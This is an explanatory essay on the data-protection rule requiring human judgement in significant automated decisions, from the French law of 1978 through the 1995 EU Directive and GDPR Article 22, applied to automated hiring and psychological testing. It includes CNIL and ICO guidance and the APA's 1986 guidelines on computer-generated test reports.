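# The requirement of human judgement in computer-aided decisions, and its application to personnel selection and psychological testing

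## The rule and its wording since 1978

The human-judgement requirement is a rule of data protection law that allows a computer to help make a significant decision about a person but not to make it alone. France enacted the earliest version in January 1978. The European Community adopted its own version in the Data Protection Directive of 1995, and the European Union kept the rule, reworded, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The rule affects lenders and welfare offices as well as employers. Hiring is a good case to study because a machine can give a psychological test, mark it and act on the result without anyone reading the answers.

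The rule restricts only solely automated decisions, in which no person had real influence over the outcome of the particular case. It does not restrict decision support, in which a person weighs the computer's output along with other factors and then decides.

### Tests, scores and 1,000 applicants

A psychological test is a set of questions or tasks that everyone takes under the same conditions and that the tester marks in the same way. Ability tests have right answers. For example, the applicant continues a series of numbers, or reads a paragraph and picks the conclusion that follows from it. Personality questionnaires, which have no right answers, consist of statements such as "I finish what I start", and the applicant marks how well each one fits, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

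To score an ability test, the software counts the correct answers. For a questionnaire, it adds up the answers to all the statements about one trait, reversing the scores for statements that describe the opposite of the trait, so a 5 for "I often leave jobs half done" counts as a 1 towards conscientiousness. The total is a raw score. An employer can't interpret a raw score of 38 without knowing how other people did, so the software compares it with the scores of a reference group and gives, for instance, a percentile. An applicant at the 80th percentile did better than 80 per cent of that group. If the employer wants one number per person, someone also has to decide how much weight each score gets. If ability counts for 60 per cent and conscientiousness for 40, an applicant at the 80th percentile for ability and the 55th for conscientiousness gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 55 = 70. Combining scores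 by a fixed formula, without using anyone's overall impression of the applicant, is called mechanical combination.

An employer has 20 posts to fill and 1,000 applicants, who all take an online ability and personality test. Each gets a score from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews the 100 who score highest. This is a ranking, in which the software puts people in order and the employer takes them from the top. The employer could instead fix a cut-off score in advance, such as 65, and reject everyone below it, however many remain. In practice a ranking also produces a cut-off, which is the hundredth person's score. If that is 71, an applicant with 70 is not interviewed. She would have scored 72.5 if the employer had weighted ability at 70 per cent, though the other applicants' scores and the cut-off would have changed as well.

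Interviewers choose the 20 from the 100, so people decide who gets a job. But the other 900 are rejected without anyone looking at them, which is the kind of decision the rule is about.

The quality of the employer's choice depends on the test's validity, meaning how well it predicts what it is supposed to predict. Psychologists often express validity as a correlation between test scores and later job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the validity is 0.3, and scores and performance both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the 100 interviewees will include about 22 of the 100 applicants who would have done the job best, compared with 10 if the interviewees were chosen by lot. Even at a validity of 0.5, where the figure is about 32, most of the best 100 are among the 900 rejected.

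### Why France wanted a rule

The French rule came out of a scandal over government files. In 1974 the press revealed SAFARI, a project to use the social security number as a single identifier across all public registers, which would have made them easy to link. The affair eventually led to the creation of a data protection authority, the CNIL. According to its first report, *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980), people feared a "hunt for the French". The government forbade new links between files unless the prime minister authorised them, and set up a twelve-member commission under the vice-president of the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court.

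The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975), often called the Tricot commission after its general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot, looked for actual harm and found little, but its members worried about future harm. Private agencies, for example, were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet use automated files.

One worry was the computer's reputation for never being wrong. A computer can catch contradictions in the data and purely logical errors, the commission wrote, but it has no "capacity for astonishment" at false data or at a slanted or legally objectionable inference. Its results still carry authority, and whoever ordered them usually has an interest in invoking it. In hiring, for example, a recruiter who would hesitate to tell an applicant "I didn't take to you" could say "you scored 70" without embarrassment.

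The commission also worried that computers sort people into categories. It thought that the machine would always miss some nuances of feeling and morality. Computing would be useful, in its view, if people used it to inform and prepare a decision but not to take it, and really exercised their judgement before settling the matter. It considered leaving the appraisal of human situations wholly to the machine an abdication. The members made one exception, for decisions that have to be automatic in any case. The claim about nuances is a prediction about what machines can do, and it could turn out to be wrong if machines improve. The objection about abdication would still apply, because it concerns what officials and managers owe to the people they judge.

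The Commission Informatique et libertés returned to the point when it discussed computer models used for planning. It argued that the person formally in charge usually cannot analyse such a model and has only common sense to set against a great display of apparently scientific means, so power shifts to the specialists who built it. The Commission's examples were urban transport and river basins, not job applicants, but its remedy resembles the later rule. It recommended treating the model as one working tool among others and never relying on its conclusions alone.

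The commission's proposals on employment were more modest. It wanted employers to inform and consult works councils, the elected staff bodies in French firms, before introducing computers into personnel management. Such uses included selection for training, promotion and the preparation of redundancies. The matters for consultation included the shares of automation and case-by-case human appraisal, so employers and staff would discuss the balance in each firm. In its conclusion, the commission acknowledged that it had drafted few substantive rules and had relied mainly on procedures and an independent supervisory body.

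### The law of 1978

The government tabled its bill in the autumn of 1976, and Parliament debated it a year later. During that debate, Lederman, Rosette and Ooghe (1977) proposed a rival text for the Communist group in the Senate, *Proposition de loi sur les libertés, les fichiers et l'informatique*. They feared that relying on computers alone would produce a "stereotyped image" of a person, contrary to what he really is. Their Article 4 would have barred judicial and administrative decisions appraising human conduct from being based solely on automated processing. It did not mention private decisions, so the employer in the example could have gone on rejecting 900 people by score. For private firms, the senators relied on works councils, which could have refused systems that dealt with the firm's own employees, a group that does not include job applicants.

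Parliament chose a different structure. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), the bill as the upper house amended it on 17 November, already contained a special rule for courts, and the law of 6 January 1978 kept it. Section 2 of that law consists of two sentences, and the difference between them comes down to one word:

- No court decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct may have as its basis (*pour fondement*) automated processing that defines the profile or personality of the person concerned.
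- No administrative or private decision of that kind may have such processing as its sole basis (*pour seul fondement*).

A judge therefore could not base a decision even partly on a computer's personality profile, but an official or employer could if the decision also had another basis. Section 3 gave everyone the right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them. On a natural reading, the applicant with 70 points could have asked how the employer weighted ability against conscientiousness.

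She might also have been able to rely on section 2, since her rejection is a private decision and the questionnaire half of the test describes her personality. Whether the employer was appraising her "conduct" is arguable, though conscientiousness is a tendency to behave in certain ways. Her case would have been weak if the employer had used only a number-series test, because solving puzzles is hardly conduct and a numeracy score hardly describes a personality.

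### The European drafts and the 1995 Directive

Few countries followed France. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) names only two others that had such a provision before the Directive: Portugal, in Article 16 of its data protection law of April 1991, and Spain, in Article 12 of its law of 29 October 1992. Both countries replaced those laws by the end of the 1990s. The European Commission was already drafting the Directive when Spain passed its law, and had published a second version two weeks earlier.

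The European Commission's first draft of the directive, from 1990, follows the second French sentence closely. Article 14(2) gave people a right not to be subject to an "administrative or private decision" that involves an assessment of their conduct and has as its "sole basis" automatic processing defining their "profile or personality". The draft left out the stricter French rule for courts. It also gave a new reason for the right. As Bygrave quotes it, the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, which they lose when an institution decides on their "data shadow" alone. The concern was now for the person affected, who has no one to persuade, whereas the French commission had worried chiefly that the person deciding might defer to the machine.

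The European Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) moved the right to its own article, Article 16, and reworded it to define more precisely the limited cases it was meant for. The right now concerned decisions "adversely affecting" a person and based solely on processing that defines a "personality profile". A new second paragraph allowed exceptions. The phrase about human judgement having its place comes from the accompanying commentary, which includes examples from hiring.

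Removing "conduct" ended the need to argue about whether answering a questionnaire is a form of behaviour. But the new draft also replaced "profile or personality", which had left room for other kinds of profile, with "personality profile", which seems to exclude them. So it would have done little for an applicant who failed the number-series test.

She would have done much better under the final text. A list of drafting papers published by CIPIL, a law research centre in Cambridge, shows that the member states' working party met about the draft from February 1991 into 1994. The Directive of October 1995 put the right in Article 15(1). It applies to a decision that "produces legal effects" for a person or "significantly affects" them, and that is based solely on automated processing of data "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". The article's examples of such aspects are performance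 at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct, followed by "etc." "Conduct", earlier a condition of the rule, thus returned as one of four examples. Performance at work, which selection tests are designed to predict, comes first. Bygrave takes "personal aspects" to cover a person's abilities, behaviour, preferences or needs, and on that reading an ability test falls within the rule as easily as a personality questionnaire.

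The word "adversely" was later dropped. Bygrave accepts that its removal might signal an intention to widen the right, but thinks it extremely doubtful that Article 15(1) covers a decision with purely beneficial effects, and concludes that the decision must be significantly adverse. On that reading, the result in the example is roughly the same as under the 1992 wording. The 100 people invited to interview have little to object to, while the other 900 have lost the chance of a job, which is a significant effect on any sensible reading.

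The rule also changed from a prohibition to a right, which is less visible but may have mattered more in practice. The French law imposes a prohibition on the decision-maker, while the European texts, from 1990 on, give a right to the person the decision is about. Bygrave points out that a member state could therefore comply with the Directive by letting people object to fully automated decisions, which would go ahead if nobody objected. Norway did this, while Belgium enacted a prohibition. A prohibition requires the employer with 1,000 applicants to have someone consider all 900 rejections, but a right to object requires this only for applicants who know about the right and write in.

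### The GDPR and the French law after it

Article 22(1) of the GDPR is still worded as a person's right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", which produces legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, interpreted this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. In this respect European law has returned to the form of the French law of 1978, which was also a prohibition.

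The words "including profiling" also change what the rule covers. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Under the Directive, the right applied only where there was an evaluation of that kind. On the plain wording of Article 22(1), profiling is only one kind of automated processing covered. For example, software that rejects every applicant who has not ticked the box for a driving licence does not evaluate anyone's character or ability, which would have been a serious objection to applying the right under the Directive. The right appears to apply under the GDPR, because the rejection is solely automated and deprives the applicant of the chance of a job. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what the right is for.

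French legislators considered the new text broader than their own law. A 2018 Senate amendment, reproduced in the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022), sought to extend French law to decisions that significantly affect a person without producing legal effects, and to all automated processing of personal data. The same round of changes kept the old distinction between court decisions and other decisions. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), drafted for the National Assembly, provided that a court decision appraising someone's behaviour may not rest on an automated evaluation of personality at all, while other decisions may not rest on automated evaluation alone. Forteza objected to a Senate version that would have banned only court decisions based on profiling, arguing that it would protect people less than a ban covering automated processing of personal data in general.

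The main changes of wording look like this:

| Text | "conduct" | "adversely" | "personality profile" | "personal aspects" | "profiling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978, section 2 | the decision must appraise it | no | "profile or personality" | no | no |
| Commission draft, 1990, Article 14(2) | the decision must assess it | no | "profile or personality" | no | no |
| Commission draft, 1992, Article 16(1) | no | yes | yes | no | no |
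| Directive, 1995, Article 15(1) | one example of a personal aspect | replaced by "significantly" | no | yes | no |
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | no | "similarly significantly" | no | only in the definition of profiling | yes, as one case of automated processing |

All five provisions use "sole" or "solely", and most of the difficulty of the rule comes from that word. Taken literally, it would mean the rule never applied, since people write the programs, and in the example somebody chose to weight ability at 60 per cent. Bygrave therefore asks whether a person actively exercised any real influence on the outcome of the particular decision. That test is an interpretation, because the provisions limit what a computer may do by itself without saying what a human being has to do. In 1975 the Commission Informatique et libertés had asked that the person really exercise judgement before deciding, but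 none of the five provisions adopted that condition.

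## The Commission's 1992 explanation and its examples from hiring

The commentary that the European Commission published with its second draft of the Directive, in October 1992, is the closest it came to explaining what the person has to do. The commentary was never law, and the 1995 Directive replaced some of the wording it explained. But the Directive kept the word "solely", and the commentary's two examples from hiring are about that word. Bygrave found the drafting papers little help in general, but he cites these examples to support his own reading of "solely".

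### Adverse, automatic, and about personality

Draft Article 16(1) covered a decision only if it was adverse to the person, resulted solely from automatic processing, and applied a personality profile.

According to the European Commission, a decision is adverse if someone can invoke it against a person and it has consequences for that person. Sending a commercial brochure to people selected by computer does not qualify, even if the selection is fully automatic and uses a profile of likely buyers, because the recipients can throw the brochure away. A rejected job applicant has lost more than they have. Bygrave argues that a decision can affect people significantly even if it leaves their situation unchanged, so he does not accept the possible objection that the applicant is only back where she was before she applied. His example is a round of psychometric testing after which none of the applicants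 gets a job.

The brochure example is less helpful when the brochure advertises jobs. People who receive it have nothing to complain about, but the European Commission did not discuss the people the computer left out, who may have missed a chance they never heard of.

Software applies a personality profile, in the European Commission's sense, only if it compares a person's data with a standard pattern that someone considers good or bad. For example, an employer might decide that good sales staff are outgoing and not easily upset, and have the software score all applicants by how closely they fit that pattern. The employer might also define a bad pattern, such as the traits of people likely to leave within a year, and reject applicants who match it. The Commission contrasts this with a cash dispenser that refuses money to a customer who has exceeded his credit limit. The refusal is adverse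 and no person takes part in it, but the machine has only compared a sum with a limit.

The European Commission's explanation of "solely" is the longest of the three. What the draft prohibited, it wrote, was "the strict application by the user of the results produced by the system". The user here is the employer, not the applicant who sits at the screen. Data processing could help the employer to decide, but it could not be the end of the matter, and "human judgement must have its place". The European Commission then described two practices that would break this principle:

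- An employer rejects a job-seeker solely because of his results in a computerised psychological evaluation.
- An employer uses such software to produce lists that give applicants marks and put them in order of preference, solely on the basis of a personality test.

### The employer who follows the result to the letter

The European Commission described an employer who has the results in hand and does exactly what they indicate. The phrase "strict application by the user" matters because it means that a person applies the results, whereas the words "solely automated" suggest software that sends out rejections with no one involved.

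Suppose that in the example of the 1,000 applicants, a personnel manager receives the ranking, draws a line under the hundredth name and signs 900 rejection letters. This is rubber-stamping, the formal approval of an automated result without considering whether it is right. Under the European Commission's explanation, it is as unacceptable as the overnight emails. Bygrave's test of real influence gives the same result for the 1995 text, even if the decision is formally in a person's name.

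It is harder to say what the manager should have done instead. In the two examples, the fault is that the test is the "sole basis" of the decision, which suggests that the employer needs further information, such as an application form or an interview. The remark about human judgement suggests that someone has to think, whatever information they use. An employer could meet either requirement without meeting the other. If the software adds ten points to the test score for every year of experience, the test is no longer the sole basis of the ranking, but nobody has exercised judgement. A psychologist who looks only at the test does exercise judgement if they disregard an applicant's score after noticing that she gave the same answer to the last thirty questions.

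The second demand seems closer to what the European Commission meant, since the Commission stated the principle in terms of judgement and used the examples to illustrate it. On this reading, extra data would not be enough unless a person weighed it.

### Why a ranked list is among the examples

The European Commission counted the use of software to list candidates in order of preference as a breach, although its own definition required a decision with consequences for the person. An employer who has only printed such a list has not yet made a decision, as it would by rejecting someone.

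The European Commission may have assumed that the employer would follow the list, in which case a low ranking would in effect be a rejection. Or it may have regarded the ranking itself as the decision, because an applicant in 640th place has no real prospect of the job whatever happens next. The first explanation fits the rest of the commentary better, because the Commission expressly allowed decision support, and a ranking that a recruiter reads alongside the applications and sometimes departs from is a typical case of it.

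The applicant with 70 points lost her interview because of the order in which the software ranked people. Even on that narrower reading, then, the employer with 1,000 applicants cannot excuse itself by saying that the software only ranked people and rejected nobody.

However, the example may not fit her case. The European Commission wrote of a ranking "on the sole basis of a test of personality", but her employer gave 60 per cent of the weight to ability. The example of the rejected job-seeker would probably help her more, because "computerized psychological evaluation" is a broader term that could include an ability test, although the draft still required a personality profile.

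### More danger, more judgement

The European Commission explained that, under the new second paragraph of Article 16, the share of human judgement had to be in proportion to the danger that a decision made entirely by computer, using a personality profile, would pose to the individual. Under this rule, an employer might let a questionnaire alone decide which of two induction courses a new recruit attends, have someone look briefly at each rejection in the first round of a large recruitment, and have someone read the whole file before dismissing an employee. This would address the practical objection that nobody has time to study each of 900 applications as closely as a dismissal.

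However, draft Article 16(2) made two exceptions to the right without setting out a scale or mentioning danger, proportion or human judgement. The first covered decisions authorised by a law that also protected the person's legitimate interests. The second covered decisions taken in the course of entering into or performing a contract, provided that the person got what they had asked for or that suitable measures protected their interests, including arrangements for them to defend their point of view.

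The contract exception distinguishes at most two levels of danger. An applicant who gets the job needs no human involvement, and an applicant who is rejected may argue her case. The European Commission's example of automated lending works in much the same way. The level of danger depends only on whether the applicant is accepted, so losing a summer job counts the same as losing a career. Bygrave also doubts that acceptance is always harmless. The 1995 Directive kept the contract exception, and as he reads it, an employer could appoint someone on psychometric testing alone. The new employee might have found the testing demeaning, or it might have failed to show that she was qualified for a better post.

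Five weeks after the draft appeared, Belgium's data protection authority, the Commission de la protection de la vie privée, identified a different weakness. Its *Avis n° 16/92 du 20 novembre 1992* (1992) accepted that there could be exceptions, but the Commission wanted the safeguards spelled out. It proposed that whoever took the decision should also have to give detailed reasons, to prevent stock formulas and sham hearings. An employer can let rejected applicants write in and then send them all the same reply. In 1992 it was harder to explain why a particular applicant failed without looking at her case, though software can now write a plausible individual explanation for each of 900 people. The 1995 Directive did not include the proposal.

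Article 13(5) of the draft let people learn the reasoning applied in any automatic processing whose outcome was invoked against them. The applicant with 70 points could therefore have found out how the software weighted her two scores, but not whether a manager had considered her views on it.

### The French regulator changes its position

In 1985, seven years before the commentary, the French authority, the CNIL, came across ranking software and did not object to it. That year it inspected recruitment consultancies. The trade consisted of about 100 small firms that looked for candidates for client companies. The CNIL reported in its *6e rapport d'activité* (1986) that few of them knew the law of 1978. They kept the results of personality tests and handwriting analyses for between four months and five years, and candidates could hardly ever see their own files.

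Some programs on the market ranked candidates by partly subjective criteria. The CNIL considered whether this broke section 2 of the law, which barred private decisions based solely on a computer-generated personality profile. It concluded that this was not a breach, because the client company makes the final hiring decision and the consultancy only advises.

This argument is weak because the client chooses only among the names that the consultancy sends. If the software ranks a candidate fortieth and the consultancy sends the first ten names, she has lost the job before the client decides anything. The CNIL's focus on who makes the appointment protects the people on the shortlist, who need protection least, but not those whom the software has already removed. The European Commission's example of the ranked list is better in this respect.

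The CNIL's recommendation of 15 October 1985 applied only to consultancies, which were to collect only the information a vacancy required and to give candidates the results of any tests. The CNIL also reminded them of section 2 and said it wanted to prohibit any automated method of producing "profiles" of job-seekers, which is hard to reconcile with its tolerance of the ranking software. Its president, Jacques Fauvet, was evidently uneasy. In the preface to the same report, he predicted that decision aids would imperceptibly become decisions, and asked whether the law could then still prohibit such decisions on the same terms.

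That year the CNIL also dealt with profiles of existing staff. Two unions complained about questionnaires at the Dunkirk works of the steelmaker Usinor, where line managers interviewed employees and the firm recorded details such as the reasons for a divorce. The CNIL had the firm suspend the collection. In the settlement that followed, Usinor dropped the questions not directly connected with the file's purpose and agreed to keep the interview results themselves off the computer. The CNIL restricted which information about employees could be stored on the computer, and did not need to consider who would make decisions about them.

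The CNIL became much stricter about recruitment in 2002. Its *Délibération n° 02-017 du 21 mars 2002 portant adoption d'une recommandation* (2002) replaced the 1985 text and covered employers who recruit for themselves as well as intermediaries. Under a heading on the prohibition of automatic profiles, the CNIL restated section 2 and concluded that nobody may exclude an application solely by automated methods, and that every application must receive a human appraisal. It recommended a ban on remote automated assessment tools that do not allow for one. An online test that emails applicants a rejection as soon as they finish would be such a tool.

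The CNIL presented this as a simple consequence of the statute, but it went further. Section 2 says what may not be the sole basis of a decision that appraises someone's conduct. The CNIL turned this prohibition into a duty for recruiters to appraise the application rather than the score, so checking that the software had added up the marks correctly would not be enough. It did not limit the duty to personality tests, so an applicant who failed a number-series test could rely on it too.

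The CNIL did not specify how long the appraisal should take or what the person making it should know about testing. Its recommendations were not binding in themselves, although section 2 was. Applicants could ask for their test results and for the reasoning used in any automated selection.

### Consent to the test instead of a human decision

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation separate from the European Community, shared the worry but chose another remedy. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation No. R (89) 2* (1989) warns against the "statistical dehumanisation" of employees, meaning profiling people or taking automatic decisions about them in a way that undermines their identity. Yet *Recommendation No. R (89) 2* (1989), which governments were to reflect in their own law, does not require a person to take the decision.

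Under its Principle 4.4, employers should not use tests of character or personality without the individual's consent, unless national law provides other safeguards, and should give him the results if he wants them. Under Principle 5.2, they should also not store or code data in a way that lets them profile an employee without his knowledge. Principle 12.3 gives an employee who faces a decision based on automatic processing the right to satisfy himself that the processing was lawful. The Council of Europe's drafters say that he must be able to examine the automatic reasoning to do this.

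If the applicant with 70 points had agreed to take the questionnaire, the employer could have let the software reject her. She could have asked for her results, but it is less clear whether she could have examined the reasoning, because Principle 12.3 is for "an employee" and she never became one. Her consent may also have been a weak safeguard, and in 1992 the European Commission refused to treat a job-seeker's consent as a sufficient one.

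Some people do not want an employer to examine their personality at all. The Council of Europe's Principle 4.4 gives them a ground for complaint even if a recruiter studies every questionnaire carefully before deciding, but the human-judgement requirement in the 1992 draft does not. The Council of Europe's drafters thought that techniques such as handwriting tests raise privacy problems whether or not their results are accurate, and that lie detectors and brainwave screening might be incompatible with respect for privacy and dignity.

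The two approaches can be combined, as in the International Labour Office's 1997 code of practice on workers' data, which Bygrave cites. The code says that employers should not base decisions about a worker solely on automated processing, and that the worker may also object to a personality test. In Principle's *New Council of Europe recommendation on processing of employee's personal data* reports that the Council of Europe adopted a new employment recommendation in April 2015 because the old one dated from before the growth of the internet.

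### The former British code

The British regulator published guidance in March 2002, according to Brightmine's *Data Protection and employment practice (3)*. The CNIL recommended its ban the same month, but the British guidance allowed what the CNIL wanted to stop. Personnel Today's *Code of practice on recruitment and selection* summarised the guidance as letting employers base a decision solely on automated shortlisting if they told applicants, explained the logic and let them challenge the result.

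The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), kept to this approach in a later version, *The employment practices code*, where it recommended that employers tell applicants about automated shortlisting and take any objections into account before the final decision. The code created no new legal duties, and employers could comply with the law in other ways, though the ICO expected to cite the code in enforcement action.

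Like any right to object, this helps only the applicants who use it, and they may gain little. Manwaring, an adviser quoted in Personnel Today on automatic psychometric tests, thought candidates should have 21 days to ask for reconsideration, and pointed out that the person reconsidering could still reject them.

The British code was more demanding than the French recommendation in one respect. The ICO wanted employers to test the shortlisting system and keep its results under review, to make sure that it applied their criteria properly and fairly to everyone. For example, the software might fail to reverse the scores for "I often leave jobs half done", so that agreeing with the statement raises an applicant's conscientiousness score. A manager who reads one file at a time may well accept each total, but someone who tests the system with a few invented applicants, with answers chosen to give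 a known result, should find the mistake quickly.

The code is no longer in use. In its *Recruitment and selection impact assessment summary* (2023), the ICO said the code dated from 2011, was no longer publicly available, and was being replaced with separate pieces of guidance. The practice the code tried to regulate has continued. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, the ICO has since found that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires.

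The old code also made a recommendation on psychological tests that fits awkwardly with its permission for automated shortlisting. The ICO wanted only people with appropriate training to use and interpret such tests, and told employers to have "properly qualified persons" assess them. But if software shortlists applicants by their personality scores, nobody interprets any individual's result, except arguably the psychologist who designed the scoring. Read strictly, the recommendation would let an employer automate a shortlist that uses exam grades but not one that uses a personality questionnaire. The ICO may only have meant that a qualified person should choose and set up the test.

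## Psychologists' own rules on computerised test interpretation

The ICO's advice that only trained people should interpret psychological tests resembles a rule that American psychologists adopted in 1986. Under that rule, a qualified person must judge whether a computer's interpretation of a test fits the individual who took it. The rule mainly protects people from being described inaccurately, while the human-judgement requirement protects them from decisions made by a computer alone, so an employer can comply with either one and still break the other.

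### How software writes a report

A computer-based test interpretation is a description of a person that software puts together from stored sentences. The software scores the test, finds the sentences that its authors attached to scores like the person's, and prints them as a report.

Moreland (1991), in *Assessment of Validity In Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, traces the method to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Patients filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire used mainly in psychiatry, on cards that a scanner could read. The software chose from 62 statements, most of which depended on a high score on a single scale. Later systems combined scales. In one, the comment that someone "may keep problems to himself too much" depended on conditions for about a dozen scales and subscales. By 1984 another system had more than 30,000 sentences, according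 to its author. The result reads like prose, though Green, in *Guidelines for Computer Testing*, observed that it often looks pasted together from standard phrases, as do many reports that psychologists write themselves.

Developers of a system can use data to decide which sentence belongs to which score. Moreland's example is a questionnaire about children, whose developers compared the scores of 431 children and adolescents with what parents, teachers and clinicians had reported about them. The software describes a child as impulsive if the score on the delinquency scale is above 79. Clinicians had rated 72 per cent of the children who scored between 80 and 89 as impulsive, so the description was wrong for more than a quarter of them. The description also added little information, because clinicians had rated 68 per cent of all the children as impulsive.

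Few systems had even this much support. When psychologists tried to build similar rules for the MMPI, most people's profiles matched none of them. Developers therefore asked an expert to write the sentences, using research where it existed and clinical experience otherwise.

### A profile that does not fit the person

Suppose that the employer with 1,000 applicants also buys a printed report on each of them. The applicant with 70 points is at the 55th percentile for conscientiousness. The software also scores two traits that do not count towards her total:

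| Scale | Her percentile | Condition in the software | Stored sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 55 | between 40 and 60 | "She is about as organised as most people." |
| Sociability | 9 | below 10 | "She is reserved and tends to keep away from others." |
| Emotional stability | 70 | above 60, with sociability below 10 | "She is content with her own company and will probably prefer to work alone." |

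The sociability scale has five statements. She gave a 1 to "I often spend evenings with friends", "I go to most parties I am invited to" and "I regularly meet colleagues after work". She gave a 4 to "I enjoy meeting new people" and "I like working in a team". Her total is 11 out of 25, and only 9 per cent of the reference group scored lower. But she has worked night shifts at a hospital for two years. If she had worked days and answered 4 throughout, her total would have been 20, and neither of the last two sentences would have appeared.

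The software has added up correctly, and the sentences may well be true of most people with a total of 11. But the software has no question about working hours, so it describes her in the same way.

A psychologist who saw the five answers might suspect the problem, but should not simply trust the two 4s over the total. In *The Computer and the Decision-Making Process* (edited by Conoley, Gutkin and Wise, 1991), Douglas Jackson warned that interpretations of single answers are very prone to error, because one answer is much less reliable than a sum of many. In his example, a scale for aggression can predict how aggressive someone will be over time, but not whether he will kick his dog on a given day. The applicant may have chosen night work because she prefers to be alone, and the psychologist would have to ask her.

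### The dispute over unvalidated reports

The American Psychological Association (APA) adopted interim standards for automated test scoring and interpretation in 1966, soon after the first commercial service opened. Moreland reports that about a quarter of eligible American psychiatrists and psychologists used that service during its 17 years of operation. Cheap microcomputers then let many more companies sell scoring and interpretation software, and by the early 1980s the APA was getting several calls a week from members with questions or complaints.

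Joseph Matarazzo, a clinical psychologist, made the complaint public in a 1983 editorial in *Science*. He wanted to restrict the reports to qualified users until research showed that their validity did not depend on the user's training. In one of his cases, which resembles the applicant's, a man in bed with a broken hip answered that he stayed at home most of the time, and the computer described him as reclusive and withdrawn.

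In *Computerized Clinical Psychological Test Interpretations*, Matarazzo (1986) accepted that computerised reports might soon validly describe a unique person without a clinician's help. Until research established that, he argued, clinicians trained in their use should treat them as tools, and nobody should treat them as a substitute for professional education. The subtitle, "Unvalidated Plus All Mean and No Sigma", uses the statistical terms for the average and the spread, presumably to make the point that a report describes the typical person with a given score and leaves out how much such people differ.

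Matarazzo's objection would therefore lapse if the reports turned out to be accurate enough. The French commission's charge of abdication would not.

Green replied in *Science* that Matarazzo had gone a little far in seeming to condemn all computerised testing. Psychologists worried much less about a computer giving a test than about a computer interpreting one, and a navy research group had just moved the American armed forces' aptitude tests to computer without major difficulties. Two other defenders, Raymond Fowler and James Butcher, had each developed MMPI systems, and Moreland worked for a company in the business. The critics also had an interest, since a restriction to qualified users would protect psychologists from competition.

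The studies that Moreland reviewed mostly support Matarazzo's complaint about the evidence. In a 1969 study, MMPI experts rated 28 patients from their test profiles and computer reports, and the ratings correlated only 0.22 on average with those of the patients' own therapists. In Moreland's study of 70 profiles and two commercial systems, the average was 0.36. The way accuracy was measured partly explains these low correlations, because readers of the same report often disagreed about what it implied, and terms such as "mild" and "often" were hard to turn into numbers.

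Other researchers asked the professionals who bought the reports to rate the reports' accuracy. Moreland came to prefer this method because it was more practical. Its weakness is that professionals will rate a sentence such as "she sometimes worries about the future" as accurate even though it is true of nearly everyone.

However, psychologists' own reports had not done much better. In a 1974 study, experts' ratings of patients directly from the MMPI correlated 0.45 with the criterion ratings, but when other people rated the patients from those experts' written reports, the correlation fell to 0.32. Moreland also cites evidence that clinicians can agree on a meaning that a score does not have. This weakens the case for Matarazzo's remedy, because a trained reader may "correct" a sentence that was right. A later review, *Computer utilization and clinical judgment in psychological assessment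 reports*, concluded that clinical judgement and computer interpretation each have weaknesses. It recommended using only validated reports and adopting strategies to reduce clinicians' errors.

### The APA's guidelines of 1986

The APA's governing council adopted guidelines on computer-based tests in February 1986, two years after its board asked two committees to write them. Conoley and colleagues reprint the full text. Under Guideline 9, computer-generated reports "should be used only in conjunction with professional judgment". The user should judge the report's validity for each person, based on knowledge of the circumstances of the test and that person's performance and characteristics.

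The APA also said that, to be qualified to do this, users should understand psychological measurement, the history of the test and the research on it, and the field in which they apply it. A personnel manager who knows the job thoroughly but has never studied testing would not qualify.

To make the check possible, test developers should give users the original scores, make the individual answers available, and explain how the software turns scores into sentences. They should also separate statements based on research from those based on an expert's opinion. With this information, a psychologist could trace a statement such as "will probably prefer to work alone" back to three answers about evenings.

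The comment on Guideline 9 limits what the psychologist may do with that discovery. The APA accepted research showing that a well-designed formula produces more valid assessments than a professional with the same information. It concluded that professionals can improve on such a system only if they use information it lacks, and that they should alter its interpretation only for "good and compelling reasons". Green, who helped write the final version, joked that the APA had come down firmly on both sides.

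The two halves are compatible, though. The applicant's night shifts are a good reason to change the sentence because the software did not have that information, but a feeling that the sentence is rather harsh is not. None of the European provisions gives this much guidance on how to exercise judgement.

The APA also warned in the guidelines that the right cut-off score depends on factors such as the error of measurement and the consequences of wrong classifications. Under Guideline 22, classifications should be consistent enough that, where this matters, most people would be placed in the same group if they took the test again. An applicant who misses the cut-off by one point could easily meet it on a retest.

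All this was advice, and APA's *Standards and Guidelines* (2026) still distinguishes mandatory standards from guidelines, which are "aspirational in intent". But such advice can have legal effects. Donald Bersoff and Paul Hofer, who wrote an early draft of the guidelines for a testing company, explain in Conoley and colleagues' volume that expert witnesses in a negligence case rely on such documents to establish what a careful psychologist would have done.

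### International guidelines and AI

The APA's ethics code, unlike its guidelines, binds its members. Under Standard 9 of the code, on assessment, psychologists remain responsible for applying and interpreting tests properly even if they use an automated service. Buros, an American centre for test reviews, includes the standard in its list *Standards Codes Guidelines*.

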